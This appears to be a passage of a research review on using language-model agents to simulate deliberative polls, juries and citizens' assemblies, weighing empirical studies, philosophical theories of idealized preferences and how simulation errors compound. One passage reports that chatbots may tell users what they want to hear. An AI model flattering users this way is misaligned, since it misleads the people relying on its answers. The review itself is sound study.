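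In one example, a participant supported some kind of wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. When the larger trained model stood in for this participant, its response included the same point. The smaller model's response only expressed agreement and praised the statement for capturing the nuances. This omission might barely change the group's statement, but anyone using the simulation to find arguments would have missed the participant's main concern.

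Even the better stand-in simulated only part of a participant's role, because it started from an opinion the real person had written. A member absent from the beginning would not have supplied one. Jarrett and colleagues name simulating the writing of that opinion as future work, and they present their stand-ins as a way to test decision procedures, not as replacements for people in real decisions.

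### How chatbots change real people's opinions

In DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues measured how chatbots influence real people. The study had no simulated participants, so its results can't show whether a model plays a person accurately. They do show which features of a deliberative poll can appear without any group discussion, and this affects how much a match between a simulation and a poll can prove.

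The 4,088 participants rated policy proposals before and after talking to a chatbot. The conversations about policy lasted 10 minutes on average, and people sent between six and seven messages. Hewitt and colleagues took the proposals from American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, including America in One Room. About half of the proposals are about how chatbots should behave, for example whether they should be inoffensive by default. The others are about taxes, benefits, elections and energy, and include a proposal to pay every adult $1,000 a month.

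The average changes in the polls had a statistically significant positive association with those after the chatbot conversations, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01). These p-values show that the association is unlikely to be a coincidence, but they don't measure its strength.

Unlike the chatbots, the polls also narrowed the overall spread of opinion and reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations, the gap was 0.03 points larger, which is indistinguishable from no change. Hewitt and colleagues suspect the results differed because chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear. Another possibility is that meeting somebody from the other party, which no chatbot user did, leads people to moderate their views. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

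A positive correlation between average changes is not enough to show that simulated deliberators reproduce a group discussion, because ten minutes alone with a chatbot also produced one. The spread of views and the partisan gap are more demanding tests, since the chatbot conversations did not reproduce those effects.

The results are more encouraging for surfacing arguments, since the chatbots evidently raised some considerations that moved people in directions similar to those in the polls. But we can learn little from an average about which arguments the chatbots missed, because an argument that matters only to a small minority would barely affect it.

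The six chatbots also had very similar effects on people's opinions, although participants rated some as much more enjoyable and convincing than others. But in the Shin-Kori simulations, the agents' starting views differed greatly between models. Models that influence people in similar ways may still simulate people very differently, so a developer can't assume that the choice of model will matter little in a simulation.

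Researchers could also use the experiment's data to test a model directly, by giving it each participant's first ratings and the chatbot's messages and asking it to predict the final ratings. This would test how well the model simulates one person's response to arguments, without requiring it to simulate a group. A model that can't predict how a 10-minute conversation changes people's ratings is unlikely to predict the effect of a weekend of deliberation.

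### Simulated juries and citizens' assemblies

No study seems to have compared a simulated jury's deliberations with those of a real one, though juries might seem an ideal test because they answer a fixed question and have to deliberate. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) gives models criminal cases and the profiles of different jurors. The simulated jurors show some patterns that psychologists have found in real ones, such as early impressions that are hard to shift. However, each simulated juror decides alone, without any group discussion.

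*12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) does simulate the discussion, but compares it with the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. The simulated juries usually failed to reach a verdict, and only one model produced any. Every run included a recognisable version of the lone dissenter, but this juror did not persuade the others.

A screenwriter decided how the film ends, so a simulation that ends differently may be no less realistic. But the study is another example of agents persuading each other less than their story requires. One possible reason is that detailed character descriptions, like the reminders in Jang and colleagues' experiments, keep the agents from changing their positions.

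There also seems to be no published comparison between a simulation and the recommendations of a full citizens' assembly. DelibSim comes closest, but it compares how well participants discuss and how consistently they reason, not what they propose. Flechtner, who appears to draw on the same runs, finds that the agents' consistency improved slightly, mainly on tractable questions. A simulation may therefore be least like a real assembly on ethically contested questions, such as abortion, which Ireland gave its assembly.

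In *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*, Veri describes a test that gives models profiles of how participants in real assemblies reasoned, then checks whether the models reproduce those patterns of argument. If they do, organisers could use them to represent perspectives missing from a small forum. This would not show that a simulated assembly would write the same recommendations as a real one, because people who reason in the same ways can still combine their views into many different sets of recommendations.

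### The comparisons side by side

The table leaves out the two jury studies, because neither compares a simulated discussion with a real one:

| Study | What researchers compared | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Support for resuming construction at three stages of the Shin-Kori poll | Three short rounds, against a month of preparation and three days of meetings | All six simulations ended with the wrong majority |
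| Chuang and colleagues | Each person's ratings and each group's spread of views | 25–30 minutes | Too much convergence, which training mostly removed; large errors about individuals remained |
| Shao | Whether groups agreed on the answer to a puzzle | One text chat | Full agreement in 85–96% of simulated groups and 51% of real ones |
| Jarrett and colleagues | Estimated satisfaction with a group statement | One written critique | Little or no loss with trained stand-ins, as scored by another model |
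| *Can LLMs deliberate?* | Quality of discussion and consistency of reasoning | One simulated discussion, against real forums | Similar quality, but little gain in consistency |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Changes in real people's opinions after chatbot conversations and after polls | 10 minutes, against full deliberative polls | Average changes positively associated; no narrowing of the spread or the partisan gap |

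The studies with many matched groups involve conversations of half an hour or less, and the only simulation of a full deliberative poll's result covers a single question. The most encouraging finding, that training on human discussions makes simulated groups behave more like real ones, comes entirely from the short conversations. Deliberative polls already produce transcripts and before-and-after surveys, so researchers could repeat the training on that data to learn whether the improvement holds when people read briefing materials, question experts and talk for a whole weekend.

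## Should an idealized deliberator reach the same conclusions as a real forum?

Suppose training on deliberative polls worked, and a simulated forum matched a real one as closely as the noise ceiling allows. That would satisfy a government that only wanted a forecast, but the simulation would also reproduce whatever was wrong with the real discussion. Many Shin-Kori participants complained that an hour of talk per session was too short. People at a forum may also miss an important fact, or keep quiet because everyone else at their table disagrees. Their conclusions are worth knowing, but they are not what people would think under ideal conditions.

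A faithful simulator copies the real forum's faults. A developer could instead try to correct them by giving the simulated participants more time and better information and discouraging them from following the crowd. These participants should sometimes disagree with the real forum. Participants in a bad simulation would too, so the developer can no longer use the forum's result to check the simulator.

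In Shao's card puzzle, agents that reasoned usually solved the original version, but most groups of them agreed on a wrong answer when words replaced the letters and numbers. Shao could tell success from failure because the puzzle has a known solution. A question like euthanasia has no known solution, so it is hard to tell whether an idealized deliberator that disagrees with a real forum has improved on the forum's conclusion or made an error.

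### When a simulated assembly rejects a recommendation

Imagine that a citizens' assembly of 100 people considers whether to keep a ban on paying kidney donors, and votes 56 to 44 to keep it. Researchers then simulate the assembly. They build each agent from one member's life story, supply the same expert evidence, and add the equivalent of several months of reading and discussion. Averaged over many runs, only 46% of the agents vote to keep the ban, so the simulated assembly rejects the real one's recommendation. At least seven explanations fit:

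| What may have happened | Which result is the better guide to idealized reflection? |
|---|---|
| The lottery happened to pick unusually many opponents of payment | The simulated one |
| The agents were more favourable to payment than the members from the start | The real one |
| The agents drifted towards the model's default opinion | The real one |
| A witness told the members how she had sold a kidney to pay a debt, and the agents never heard her | Probably the real one, unless her experience was unusual |
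| Some members privately favoured payment but voted against it to avoid looking callous | The simulated one |
| The agents learned facts that would also change the members' minds | The simulated one |
| Months of reading economics gave the agents different values | It depends on whose values should count |

Chance could plausibly explain a mismatch between the simulator and a real forum. With discussion groups of ten and the within-group correlation of 0.05 used earlier, even a perfect simulator would miss a single assembly's result by 10 points or more about one time in ten.

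Researchers can investigate most of the other explanations by surveying the members beforehand, asking the model for its default opinion, adding the witness's testimony, and holding a secret ballot. The last two explanations are much harder to tell apart. In both, the agents start with the members' initial views, read a great deal, and end up with different views for reasons they can explain, so the transcripts might look exactly the same.

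### How far a deliberative poll already idealizes

A deliberative poll is an idealization, because its advocates use it to estimate what the public would think under good conditions. Anyone who matches a simulation to such a poll is therefore aiming at something better informed than ordinary opinion. But the conditions are only modestly better, and the participants are real people who can say afterwards whether they stand by their answers.

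Coherent extrapolated volition goes much further. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before it seemed obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. A weekend of briefing and discussion can cover a short distance and perhaps the start of a medium one.

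A poll also counts each participant's final answer, regardless of motive. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve and says he wants to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the wish to kill Steve out of Fred's extrapolated wishes because a less hateful Fred would reject it, whereas a pollster would record what Fred said.

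Extrapolation may also produce no instruction, whereas a poll always produces a percentage. Yudkowsky thought that a strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%, and that the AI should leave people's options open where their future choices are unpredictable. By that standard, a simulated majority of 54% for paying kidney donors would hardly count as agreement.

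He also gave remote extrapolations more weight as warnings than as instructions. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, that would be a good reason to stop people from destroying it, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with it now. On the same principle, a simulated assembly's objection to an irreversible policy should count for more than its support for one.

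### Learning more without changing values

Developers want simulated people who think better but still care about the same things. This is difficult because, as Leike recognized, education and critical thinking tend to change people's values. He also noticed that someone who knows nothing about a subject may not know which questions to ask, and whoever helps them start may determine what they conclude. In the kidney example, an agent that reads a transplant nurse's memoir first might reach a different view from one that reads an economist first.

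Leike saw a similar conflict over compromise. If developers made simulated participants more willing to compromise than real people are, the simulated participants might find solutions that a real group would miss, but they would represent the real people less faithfully.

He suggested that developers might eventually replace each simulated person with a much smarter AI that is closely aligned with that person. Developers would still need to know what the person's values are apart from their ignorance and mistakes. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether there is a fact about what those values are.

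### Full-information theories

Peter Railton's theory of what is good for a person gives the simulator a definite standard to match. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses a version in which something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The informed self is an adviser, so it might want me to read a medical leaflet even though it would have no reason to read one itself.

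In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces such theories back to John Stuart Mill, who wanted to judge two options by asking what people thoroughly acquainted with both would prefer. One of Sobel's examples shows the appeal. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but getting what she wants would not be good for her because, unknown to her, they are incompatible and would be miserable together.

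If this theory is right, there is a fact about what each person would want with full information, even if it is hard to discover. A real forum provides some evidence of that fact because it informs its members, but its conclusion can be wrong where they lacked relevant knowledge. If the simulated assembly rejected the ban because of facts that would also change the real members' minds, its conclusion would be closer to the truth.

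However, Railton's theory is about what is good for an individual, and an assembly's members vote on what everybody should do. A developer would need a similar theory about people's political or moral reasons, and a way to combine the members' answers. Shemmer adds that my informed self can't reasonably want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me, so its advice is limited by what it could reliably explain to me. On that reading, a simulated assembly would be too idealized if its members' real counterparts could never follow its reasons.

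### Can anyone take in every relevant experience?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. To compare two lives properly, the informed self would have to know what each is like to live, but having one experience can prevent someone from knowing what another would be like without it. In his example, someone who has already experienced many possible first kisses can't experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anybody would.

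In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern presents the argument as a choice between two kinds of judge. The first lives through the lives in sequence and remembers them all, so it doesn't experience the later lives as the original person would have. The second forgets each life before starting the next, so it experiences every life properly but may reach a different verdict each time, and it is unclear which verdict should count.

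Gwern replies that the argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes, which is too much to ask of any ethical theory. In everyday life, we make rough comparisons between experiences and don't consider those comparisons worthless. It may also be acceptable if some lives can't be ranked, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

If Sobel's objection succeeds, there is no complete set of fully informed preferences for a simulator to match. If the replies succeed, there is an approximate set with gaps, which may be enough for questions on which nearly every informed judge would agree. Running more agents wouldn't fill the gaps. A developer could simulate a thousand copies of a forum member, each with a different life, such as that of a donor, a patient or someone who sold a kidney, but would still have to decide how to combine their verdicts.

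### Why should anyone obey their informed self?

In 1995, Connie Rosati doubted that a person's informed self would have authority over them. Norlin (1995) explains her argument with the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. The woman's informed self must be able to empathize with her friends to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. But if the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care what that informed self wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would enjoy it.

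Rosati also argued that the idea of a fully informed adviser is incoherent. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity means choosing which capacities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change character completely between them. It would then have no personality of its own on which to base a preference for either.

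If her first argument is right, a simulator might predict someone's informed self perfectly and still give that person no reason to follow its advice, while her second implies that there is nothing to predict. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers part of this by treating people's ideals for themselves as part of what motivates them. The insensitive woman may wish she were kinder, in which case the empathetic adviser's advice reflects something she already cares about.

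Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that the fully informed adviser raises difficult problems, not that such an adviser is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply to theories that require people to know everything about their options. She might accept a theory based on everything a person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself appeals to ordinary good conditions, in which people have the available information and are free of emotional distress. A well-run forum comes fairly close to those conditions, so her position gives the real assembly's vote more authority than a vote by far more knowledgeable agents.

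As Norlin says, it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their informed selves want. Researchers could show the assembly's members the simulation's reasons and then ask them.

### Why improve on people's actual wishes at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) compares improving people's attitudes to keeping a watch's battery charged. We charge the battery so that the watch shows the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no such reason to charge it. Similarly, improving people's attitudes makes sense if those attitudes help them discover what is valuable. If the attitudes determine what is valuable, it is unclear why better-informed ones should count for more.

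Enoch suspects that philosophers idealize people's desires because their actual desires give implausible answers. A developer who keeps adding reading material until the simulated assembly produces respectable results would be open to the same criticism. Enoch grants that philosophers who openly want to revise our ordinary idea of value can defend idealization more easily.

If there are independent facts about value, simulators and real forums are both fallible ways of finding them, and the two can agree because they make the same mistake. If there are no such facts, a developer needs a good reason for every improvement to the simulated participants.

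In his 2009 paper, Sobel argues that a person who wants something only because they have a false picture of it doesn't really want the thing as it is. He compares idealization to a careful test of ice-cream flavours, in which the tasters cleanse their palates and try the flavours in different orders. The organisers can design a good test without knowing which flavour will win.

His argument supports giving agents accurate information about what happens to people who sell their kidneys. It gives much less support to making the agents more eager to compromise. The philosophical dispute remains open, and Enoch stood by his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

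### Which idealized self?

In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a view he had found attractive, that what is valuable for you depends on what an idealized version of you would value. He asks which version this should be. People have a jumble of feelings, habits and principles, and the idealization has to turn that jumble into goals. A developer therefore can't just add knowledge and leave a fixed list of goals alone. This makes Leike's problem worse, because there may be no separate set of values for a developer to preserve.

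Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns, but can't explain to the present Carlsmith why that would be good. The present Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. The larger mind may have discovered something precious, or it may have become alien to him.

A more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Altruists see the book as brainwashing before they read it and as a revelation afterwards. It is unclear whether full information should include reading this book, and readers' approval can't settle this because the book produced that approval.

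People could try to choose a procedure for idealizing themselves, but they may be undecided or mistaken about that too. If they leave the choice to their idealized selves, they first need to know which idealized selves to ask. Any stopping point also seems arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason to have ten copies of a person think for a thousand years rather than use a hundred copies or a billion years.

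On this account, there may be no fact about which procedure has authority, even if there is a fact about where each one leads. People would have to decide for themselves how much to defer to each of their possible selves. Carlsmith still thinks those selves can be useful advisers. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would devote his life to eating bricks, and that agreement gives him a good reason not to.

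This is a reason to run a simulator under many procedures. If the simulated assembly supports payment after reading the economists first, but opposes it after reading the nurses first, neither result should be called the idealized answer. If it rejects a proposal under almost every reading order and voting rule, that result is more informative, although a bias in the model could affect all the runs. Leike suggested a related check, repeating a simulated deliberation with participants from different backgrounds to see how much the result changed.

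### Testing the direction of change

Researchers can't observe people after a thousand years of reflection, but they can observe them before and after another month of study and check whether a simulator correctly predicted how their views changed. This is the best available answer to the dilemma, because a simulation can disagree with the original forum and still make a correct prediction about real people.

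In the kidney example, the researchers might predict that another month with the new evidence would reduce support for the ban from 56% to 51%. They would then invite the members back, give them the evidence and a month to consider it, and survey them again. A fall to about 51% would suggest that the agents had learned something that also matters to people. If the members understood the evidence but didn't change their views, the agents had probably changed theirs for some other reason.

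One assembly would be too small for this test. If 10% of its members switched against the ban and 5% switched in favour of it, the net change of 5 points would have a standard error of nearly 4 points. Researchers would need many questions or much larger groups, as well as a control group that received no extra help.

The Shin-Kori data allow a crude version of the test. The share of the panel that favored resuming construction rose slightly while the panel prepared, by an amount small enough to be due to chance. In five of the six simulations, that share fell after the agents read the summaries, by as much as 28 points, and the larger falls were clearly wrong. But the agents had read far less than the panel, so this was not a fair test of how better information would affect them.

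People don't necessarily reflect more when they have more time. Participants in the 2019 Dallas poll had ten months to reconsider, and on average they moved back towards their original views. To test idealization, researchers need to vary how much people study and discuss a question, not just how long they wait before the next survey.

A longer meeting gives people more time to learn but also more time to pressure each other, and a simulator might correctly predict how their views change because it copies the pressure. Researchers should therefore ask participants privately why they changed their minds. They should also explain those reasons to people who have not been through the process, because a process can make people approve of its own effects, as the novel in Carlsmith's example does to everybody who finishes it. If these outsiders accept the reasons too, Yudkowsky would call the distance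 between the old and new views short. Even then, accurate predictions over a month would not show that the simulator stays accurate over a century, since errors can grow with time.

The conclusion we can draw from a successful test also depends on our theory of value. On Railton's theory, success is evidence about what people would want if they were fully informed. If values are independent of what anybody wants, success shows how people change but not whether they are getting closer to the truth. On Carlsmith's view, it shows what people would conclude after one kind of reflection, and they still have to decide whether to accept those conclusions.

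Some of the assembly's members may hear all the simulation's arguments and still want to keep the ban. Yudkowsky thought that a human helper should accept Fred's answer if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. A government that overruled the assembly because wiser simulated members had voted differently would be making the same claim about the assembly's members.

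## What can agreement over a few days show about much longer reflection?

Suppose a simulator one day passed every test that real people can help with. Its results matched those of real forums over a weekend, and it correctly predicted how people's views changed after another month of study. A developer who wanted to know what humanity would conclude after centuries of thought might then argue as follows:

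1. The simulator matches real forums over short horizons.
2. The process that changes opinions in early rounds also governs later ones.
3. Small errors do not build up.
4. Therefore, the simulator's conclusions after very long reflection are the ones people would reach.

The argument assumes that there is something people would conclude after much longer reflection, which Sobel and Rosati give reasons to doubt. Its first premise is that a simulator matches a real forum, and no simulator has yet done this for a full forum. All six Shin-Kori simulations ended with the wrong majority, and the models that learned to imitate the spread of views in human groups did so only for half-hour conversations. But simulators may improve quickly, so it matters how much a match would show.

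### How small errors build up

Let e(t) be the simulator's error after t rounds, in percentage points. If e(10) is 2, simulated support for a proposal is 2 points too high after ten rounds. A simple model of how the error changes is:

e(t+1) = k × e(t) + b

Here b is the new error that the simulator adds in each round, and k is the number that multiplies the existing error. If k is 0.9, a tenth of the old error disappears each round, perhaps because agents who have strayed come back to the same facts that guide real people. If k is 1, the old error stays the same. If k is 1.02, it grows by 2% a round, for example because a view with slightly too many supporters attracts more of them by looking popular.

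If the error starts at zero, then after t rounds it is b × (1 − kᵗ) ÷ (1 − k), or simply b × t when k is 1. With b at 0.1 points, the errors are:

| Rounds | k = 0.9 | k = 0.99 | k = 1 | k = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| 150 | 1.0 | 7.8 | 15 | 92 |

All four simulators look excellent after ten rounds, but after 150, one is still excellent and another is useless. The 92 means that the simulated result could be almost anywhere. It isn't a realistic forecast, because a percentage can't rise above 100, so the growth would have to slow down.

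An ordinary panel is too small to distinguish these simulators after ten rounds. The errors for k = 0.9 and k = 1.02 differ by 0.44 points, and measuring a share near 59% that precisely would take about 47,000 people, even if they did not influence each other. The Shin-Kori panel had 471. With the standard error of 2.7 points used earlier for a panel this size, a simulator could be 5 points wrong and still agree with the poll. If the error kept growing by 5 points every ten rounds and nothing removed it, it would reach 75 points after 150 rounds.

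If a round is an hour of discussion, 150 rounds is about a month of full-time work, which is much less than anyone means by idealized reflection.

Errors in random directions are less dangerous because they partly cancel out. If each round added an error of about 0.1 points that was equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical total after 150 rounds would be 1.2 points with k at 1, and about 10 points with k at 1.02. Averaging many runs would shrink these totals, but it wouldn't remove an error that always goes in the same direction, such as a drift towards the model's default opinion.

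If k is below 1, the error eventually levels off at b ÷ (1 − k), so a developer who knew k could work out the final error from a short test. The final error is about 1.5 times the error after ten rounds if k is 0.9, about 10 times if k is 0.99, and about 100 times if k is 0.999. A short test therefore puts an upper bound on the long-run error only if errors shrink, and the bound is useful only if they shrink fairly quickly.

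### Does the same process govern later rounds?

The calculation assumes that k and b stay the same forever, but real deliberation may change a lot after the first hours. People begin by learning basic facts and hearing the main arguments, and these run out. Further progress might depend on somebody inventing a new concept or noticing a new objection. If a decisive argument first comes up in round 60, and the simulator never produces it, a ten-round test could not reveal the problem.

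Early changes in opinion can be a poor guide to later ones. In the 2019 Dallas poll, participants' views on immigration became more liberal over the weekend but moved most of the way back over the next ten months, so extending the weekend's trend would have predicted the wrong direction. The poll does not directly test longer deliberation, because participants went home and stopped deliberating, but it does show that how opinions develop can change when the setting changes.

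Simulated conversations can also change as they go on. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), pairs of models talked for up to 25 turns from various opening sentences. The conversations stayed coherent for several steps, but most then fell into loops in which both models kept repeating each other's last message. Newer models or better prompts may avoid this, but a developer who had checked only the early steps would have missed the loops.

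There is also some evidence of regularity. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) reports that single conversations between models vary widely, but that agreement follows a simple pattern when researchers combine many of them. The pattern is Markovian, meaning that the chance of each next step depends only on the current state, not on how the conversation got there. This helps with extrapolation because anyone who knows the chances of moving between states can calculate where the process will end up.

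But when change is slow, the calculation can be very sensitive to small errors in the switching rates. Suppose that in each round of a real deliberation, 1% of opponents become supporters and 0.5% of supporters become opponents. Support would eventually settle at 67%. If a simulator instead has 1% of each group switching, support in the simulation would settle at 50%. If both start evenly divided, they would differ by only 2.3 points after ten rounds, which an ordinary poll could easily miss, but eventually by 17 points. Also, a regular pattern among simulated deliberators doesn't show that people follow the same pattern.

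### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

A more specific theory of how opinions change would say more about whether errors shrink. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended the DeGroot model, in which people only move towards each other's opinions, by also tying them to the views they started with:

next opinion = s × weighted average of the group's current opinions + (1 − s) × own first opinion

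The weights describe how much each person trusts every member of the group, including themselves. The number s is a person's susceptibility to influence. It ranges from 0, where they never change their opinion, to 1, where they have no continuing attachment to their first opinion and the formula becomes the DeGroot model.

For example, suppose two people rate a policy at 20 and 80 out of 100, trust each other as much as themselves, and both have a susceptibility of 0.8. The average is 50, so they move to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44 and 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56. The average is still 50, so they stay at 44 and 56 however long they talk. In the DeGroot model, both would move to 50.

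The two models have different consequences for a simulator. Suppose everybody in a simulated group is 5 points too favourable. Averaging their opinions leaves everybody 5 points too favourable, because they all have the same error. In the DeGroot model, k is therefore exactly 1 for a shared error. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people keep giving weight to their first opinions, and k equals s.

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both models to groups of five agents. The agents wrote short social-media posts for 20 rounds about the question "What kind of person is Noah?" Noah is fictional, so the language models had no facts about him. Each agent started with a different assigned attitude, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and a separate program scored how positive its posts were.

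The Friedkin–Johnsen model described most of the groups fairly well. It fitted DeepSeek V3 best (sum of residuals 0.11) and Mistral Large worst (1.65). Average susceptibility ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large. If people's susceptibility fell in the same range, and a simulator added 0.1 points of shared error per round, the error would level off at about 0.6 points with GPT-4o mini's susceptibility and 4.8 points with Mistral Large's.

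That would be good news, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it. The researchers put each agent's first opinion back into its prompt in every round, which built in the anchoring that the model describes. They also fitted about 25 parameters to 95 updates per group and did not test the fit on new discussions. No people took part, so the results can't show how human susceptibility behaves over long periods.

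A deeper problem with relying on the Friedkin–Johnsen model is that nobody in it can move outside the range of the group's starting views, because each new opinion is a weighted average of opinions somebody already held. If everyone in a group begins by rating a practice between 60 and 80, discussion can't take anybody to 20. Yet people do sometimes come to reject practices that everyone around them once accepted, and the possibility of such discoveries is a large part of why we would want to know the result of long reflection. If people followed the model, extrapolation would be fairly safe but would teach us little. The model's guarantee that errors shrink is less reliable the more long reflection could teach us.

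### Hidden anchors

Some simulated groups move outside the range of their starting views. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) gave three agents a list of symptoms and asked them to rank the most likely of 42 diseases and give a probability to each. The agents were connected in a ring, and in each of five further rounds, every agent saw its own last answer and one neighbour's, then answered again. The researchers ran ten cases three times with each of three language models.

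In one case, the probability that Llama-3.1-70B's agents gave to the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, although no agent had started that high. In 77% of Llama's runs, at least one agent's probability for the correct disease at some point rose more than 0.10 above the group's highest starting probability, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. This difference depends on the 0.10 threshold, since for all three models an agent's probability rose at least 0.02 above the group's highest starting probability in about three quarters of runs.

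Pokharel and Dantu explain this by adding a hidden anchor, a position towards which an agent moves regardless of what its neighbour thinks:

next opinion = current opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − current opinion) + β × (anchor − current opinion)

The anchor need not be anybody's starting opinion. The researchers never observe it but estimate it from how the answers change. The estimated strength of the pull, β, was between 0.34 and 0.36 for all three models, but Llama's anchors were typically far outside the range of starting views, while the other models' anchors were close to it.

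Giving every agent an extra anchor makes it easy to fit any set of answers, so Pokharel and Dantu estimated the anchors from two runs of a case and used them to predict the third. For Llama, the hidden-anchor model explained 44% of the variation in how answers changed, compared with about 5% for the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models. For Qwen, it did no better than the older models on average, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. The evidence for a hidden anchor therefore comes mainly from one language model, released in 2024, on one kind of task.

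If simulated groups that begin with very different views all end up agreeing, they have not necessarily found the answer that any reasonable group would reach. A hidden anchor would produce the same pattern wherever it lay. With β at 0.34, two groups that start 60 points apart will be only 7.5 points apart after five rounds, whether the anchor is at 10%, 50% or 90%. Convergence therefore shows that the pull is strong, but not whether it leads to a good answer. The same caution applies to the debates in which Jang and colleagues found that rooms ended close together wherever they had started.

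Moving beyond the starting views is not a sign of progress either. Llama's agents moved the most, but their average final answer was correct in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

If an anchor comes from the language model rather than the question, different models should settle in different places. Ko and Geiping (2026) found something like this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had two copies of the same model discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and after each turn they asked the agents to give their position on a scale from 1 to 5. When the agents had no assigned side, each model levelled off at its own position. For example, Grok 4.1 stayed more supportive of the statements, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below the midpoint. These positions can't all match what people would conclude about the same topics.

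The wording of the conversations also settled into a region typical of each model, and when the researchers repeated selected conversations, the wording returned to much the same region. This is weaker evidence about opinions because the regions partly reflect style. For example, Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself. When two different models argued for opposite sides, their opinions did not always converge. Several models moved towards neutrality, but Grok remained strongly supportive throughout.

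A model can pull its agents' opinions towards the truth. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ten agents based on GPT-3.5 exchange messages over 100 steps on 15 topics with known answers, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. The agents' opinions started evenly spread from strong agreement to strong disagreement, but the agents tended to reject the false claims, whatever persona they had. On the science topics, however, they rejected false claims much more firmly than they accepted the matching true ones, with average final opinions of −1.7 and +0.6 on a scale from −2 to 2. Part of the pull therefore seems to have been towards rejecting claims in general rather than towards the truth.

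Chuang and colleagues' agents stayed divided when one added instruction told them to believe only information that supported their existing views. A result after 100 steps that depends on one sentence in the prompt is weak evidence of what people would think. The researchers could check the agents' views against accepted facts, but contested moral questions have no agreed answers to check against.

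Short tests are good at detecting strong anchors in the wrong place. If β is 0.34 and the anchor is 10 points from where people would settle, the simulator adds about 3.4 points of error in the first round, which a moderately large test would reveal. A weak anchor is harder to find. With β at 0.01 and the same 10-point gap, the simulator adds only 0.1 points in the first round. This is the k = 0.99 case in the table above, where the error is 1 point after ten rounds but eventually grows to 10.

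### Why failure counts for more than success

Long reflection begins with short reflection, so if a simulator misrepresents what people think after a weekend of deliberation, we would need a special reason to expect it to be right after a century of it. Success over a weekend is only weak evidence that a simulator would be right about longer reflection, because many bad simulators would also succeed.

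Some illustrative numbers show the difference. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a simulator would be accurate over very long horizons. Suppose also that 95% of simulators that are accurate over those horizons would pass a weekend test, and so would half of the inaccurate ones. The developer's estimate should rise to only about 17% if the simulator passes and fall to about 1% if it fails.

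Passing a harder test would be stronger evidence that a simulator is accurate. If only a tenth of inaccurate simulators could pass, a pass would raise the probability that a simulator is accurate to 51%. But simulators with k = 0.9 and k = 1.02 do almost equally well over ten rounds, so making a ten-round test more varied or more precise helps only up to a point.

A simulator that fails to match a forum may still predict the results of longer reflection well. If its only problem is a wrong starting point and its errors shrink each round, more rounds will correct it. With k at 0.9 and no new errors, a 20-point error falls to about 0.1 points after 50 rounds. Relying on this requires evidence that the simulator's views move towards the conclusions people would reach, and not just towards its own anchor. Failure to match a forum is also weaker evidence against a simulator that developers have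 deliberately given more time and better information than the forum had. A wrong prediction of how people's views change with further study would count against it more.

### The case for extrapolating anyway

Extrapolating far beyond the data can be reasonable. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead because they understand how the moon and the planets move. If simulated agents changed their opinions through the same mechanisms as people, such as noticing contradictions or deciding whom to trust, developers would have a similar reason to trust the simulator in untested situations. Language models have also learned from books and letters in which people reflect over a lifetime, and from moral arguments that ran for centuries, so their training isn't limited to short conversations.

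The evidence about mechanisms is discouraging so far. In the Shin-Kori simulations, agents reached similar totals whether or not they could see each other's turns, and most changed their position when told they had just argued for the other side. People who reflect for years also forget things, grow older, have children and lose friends. A weekend forum doesn't test whether a simulator gets the effects of any of these right.

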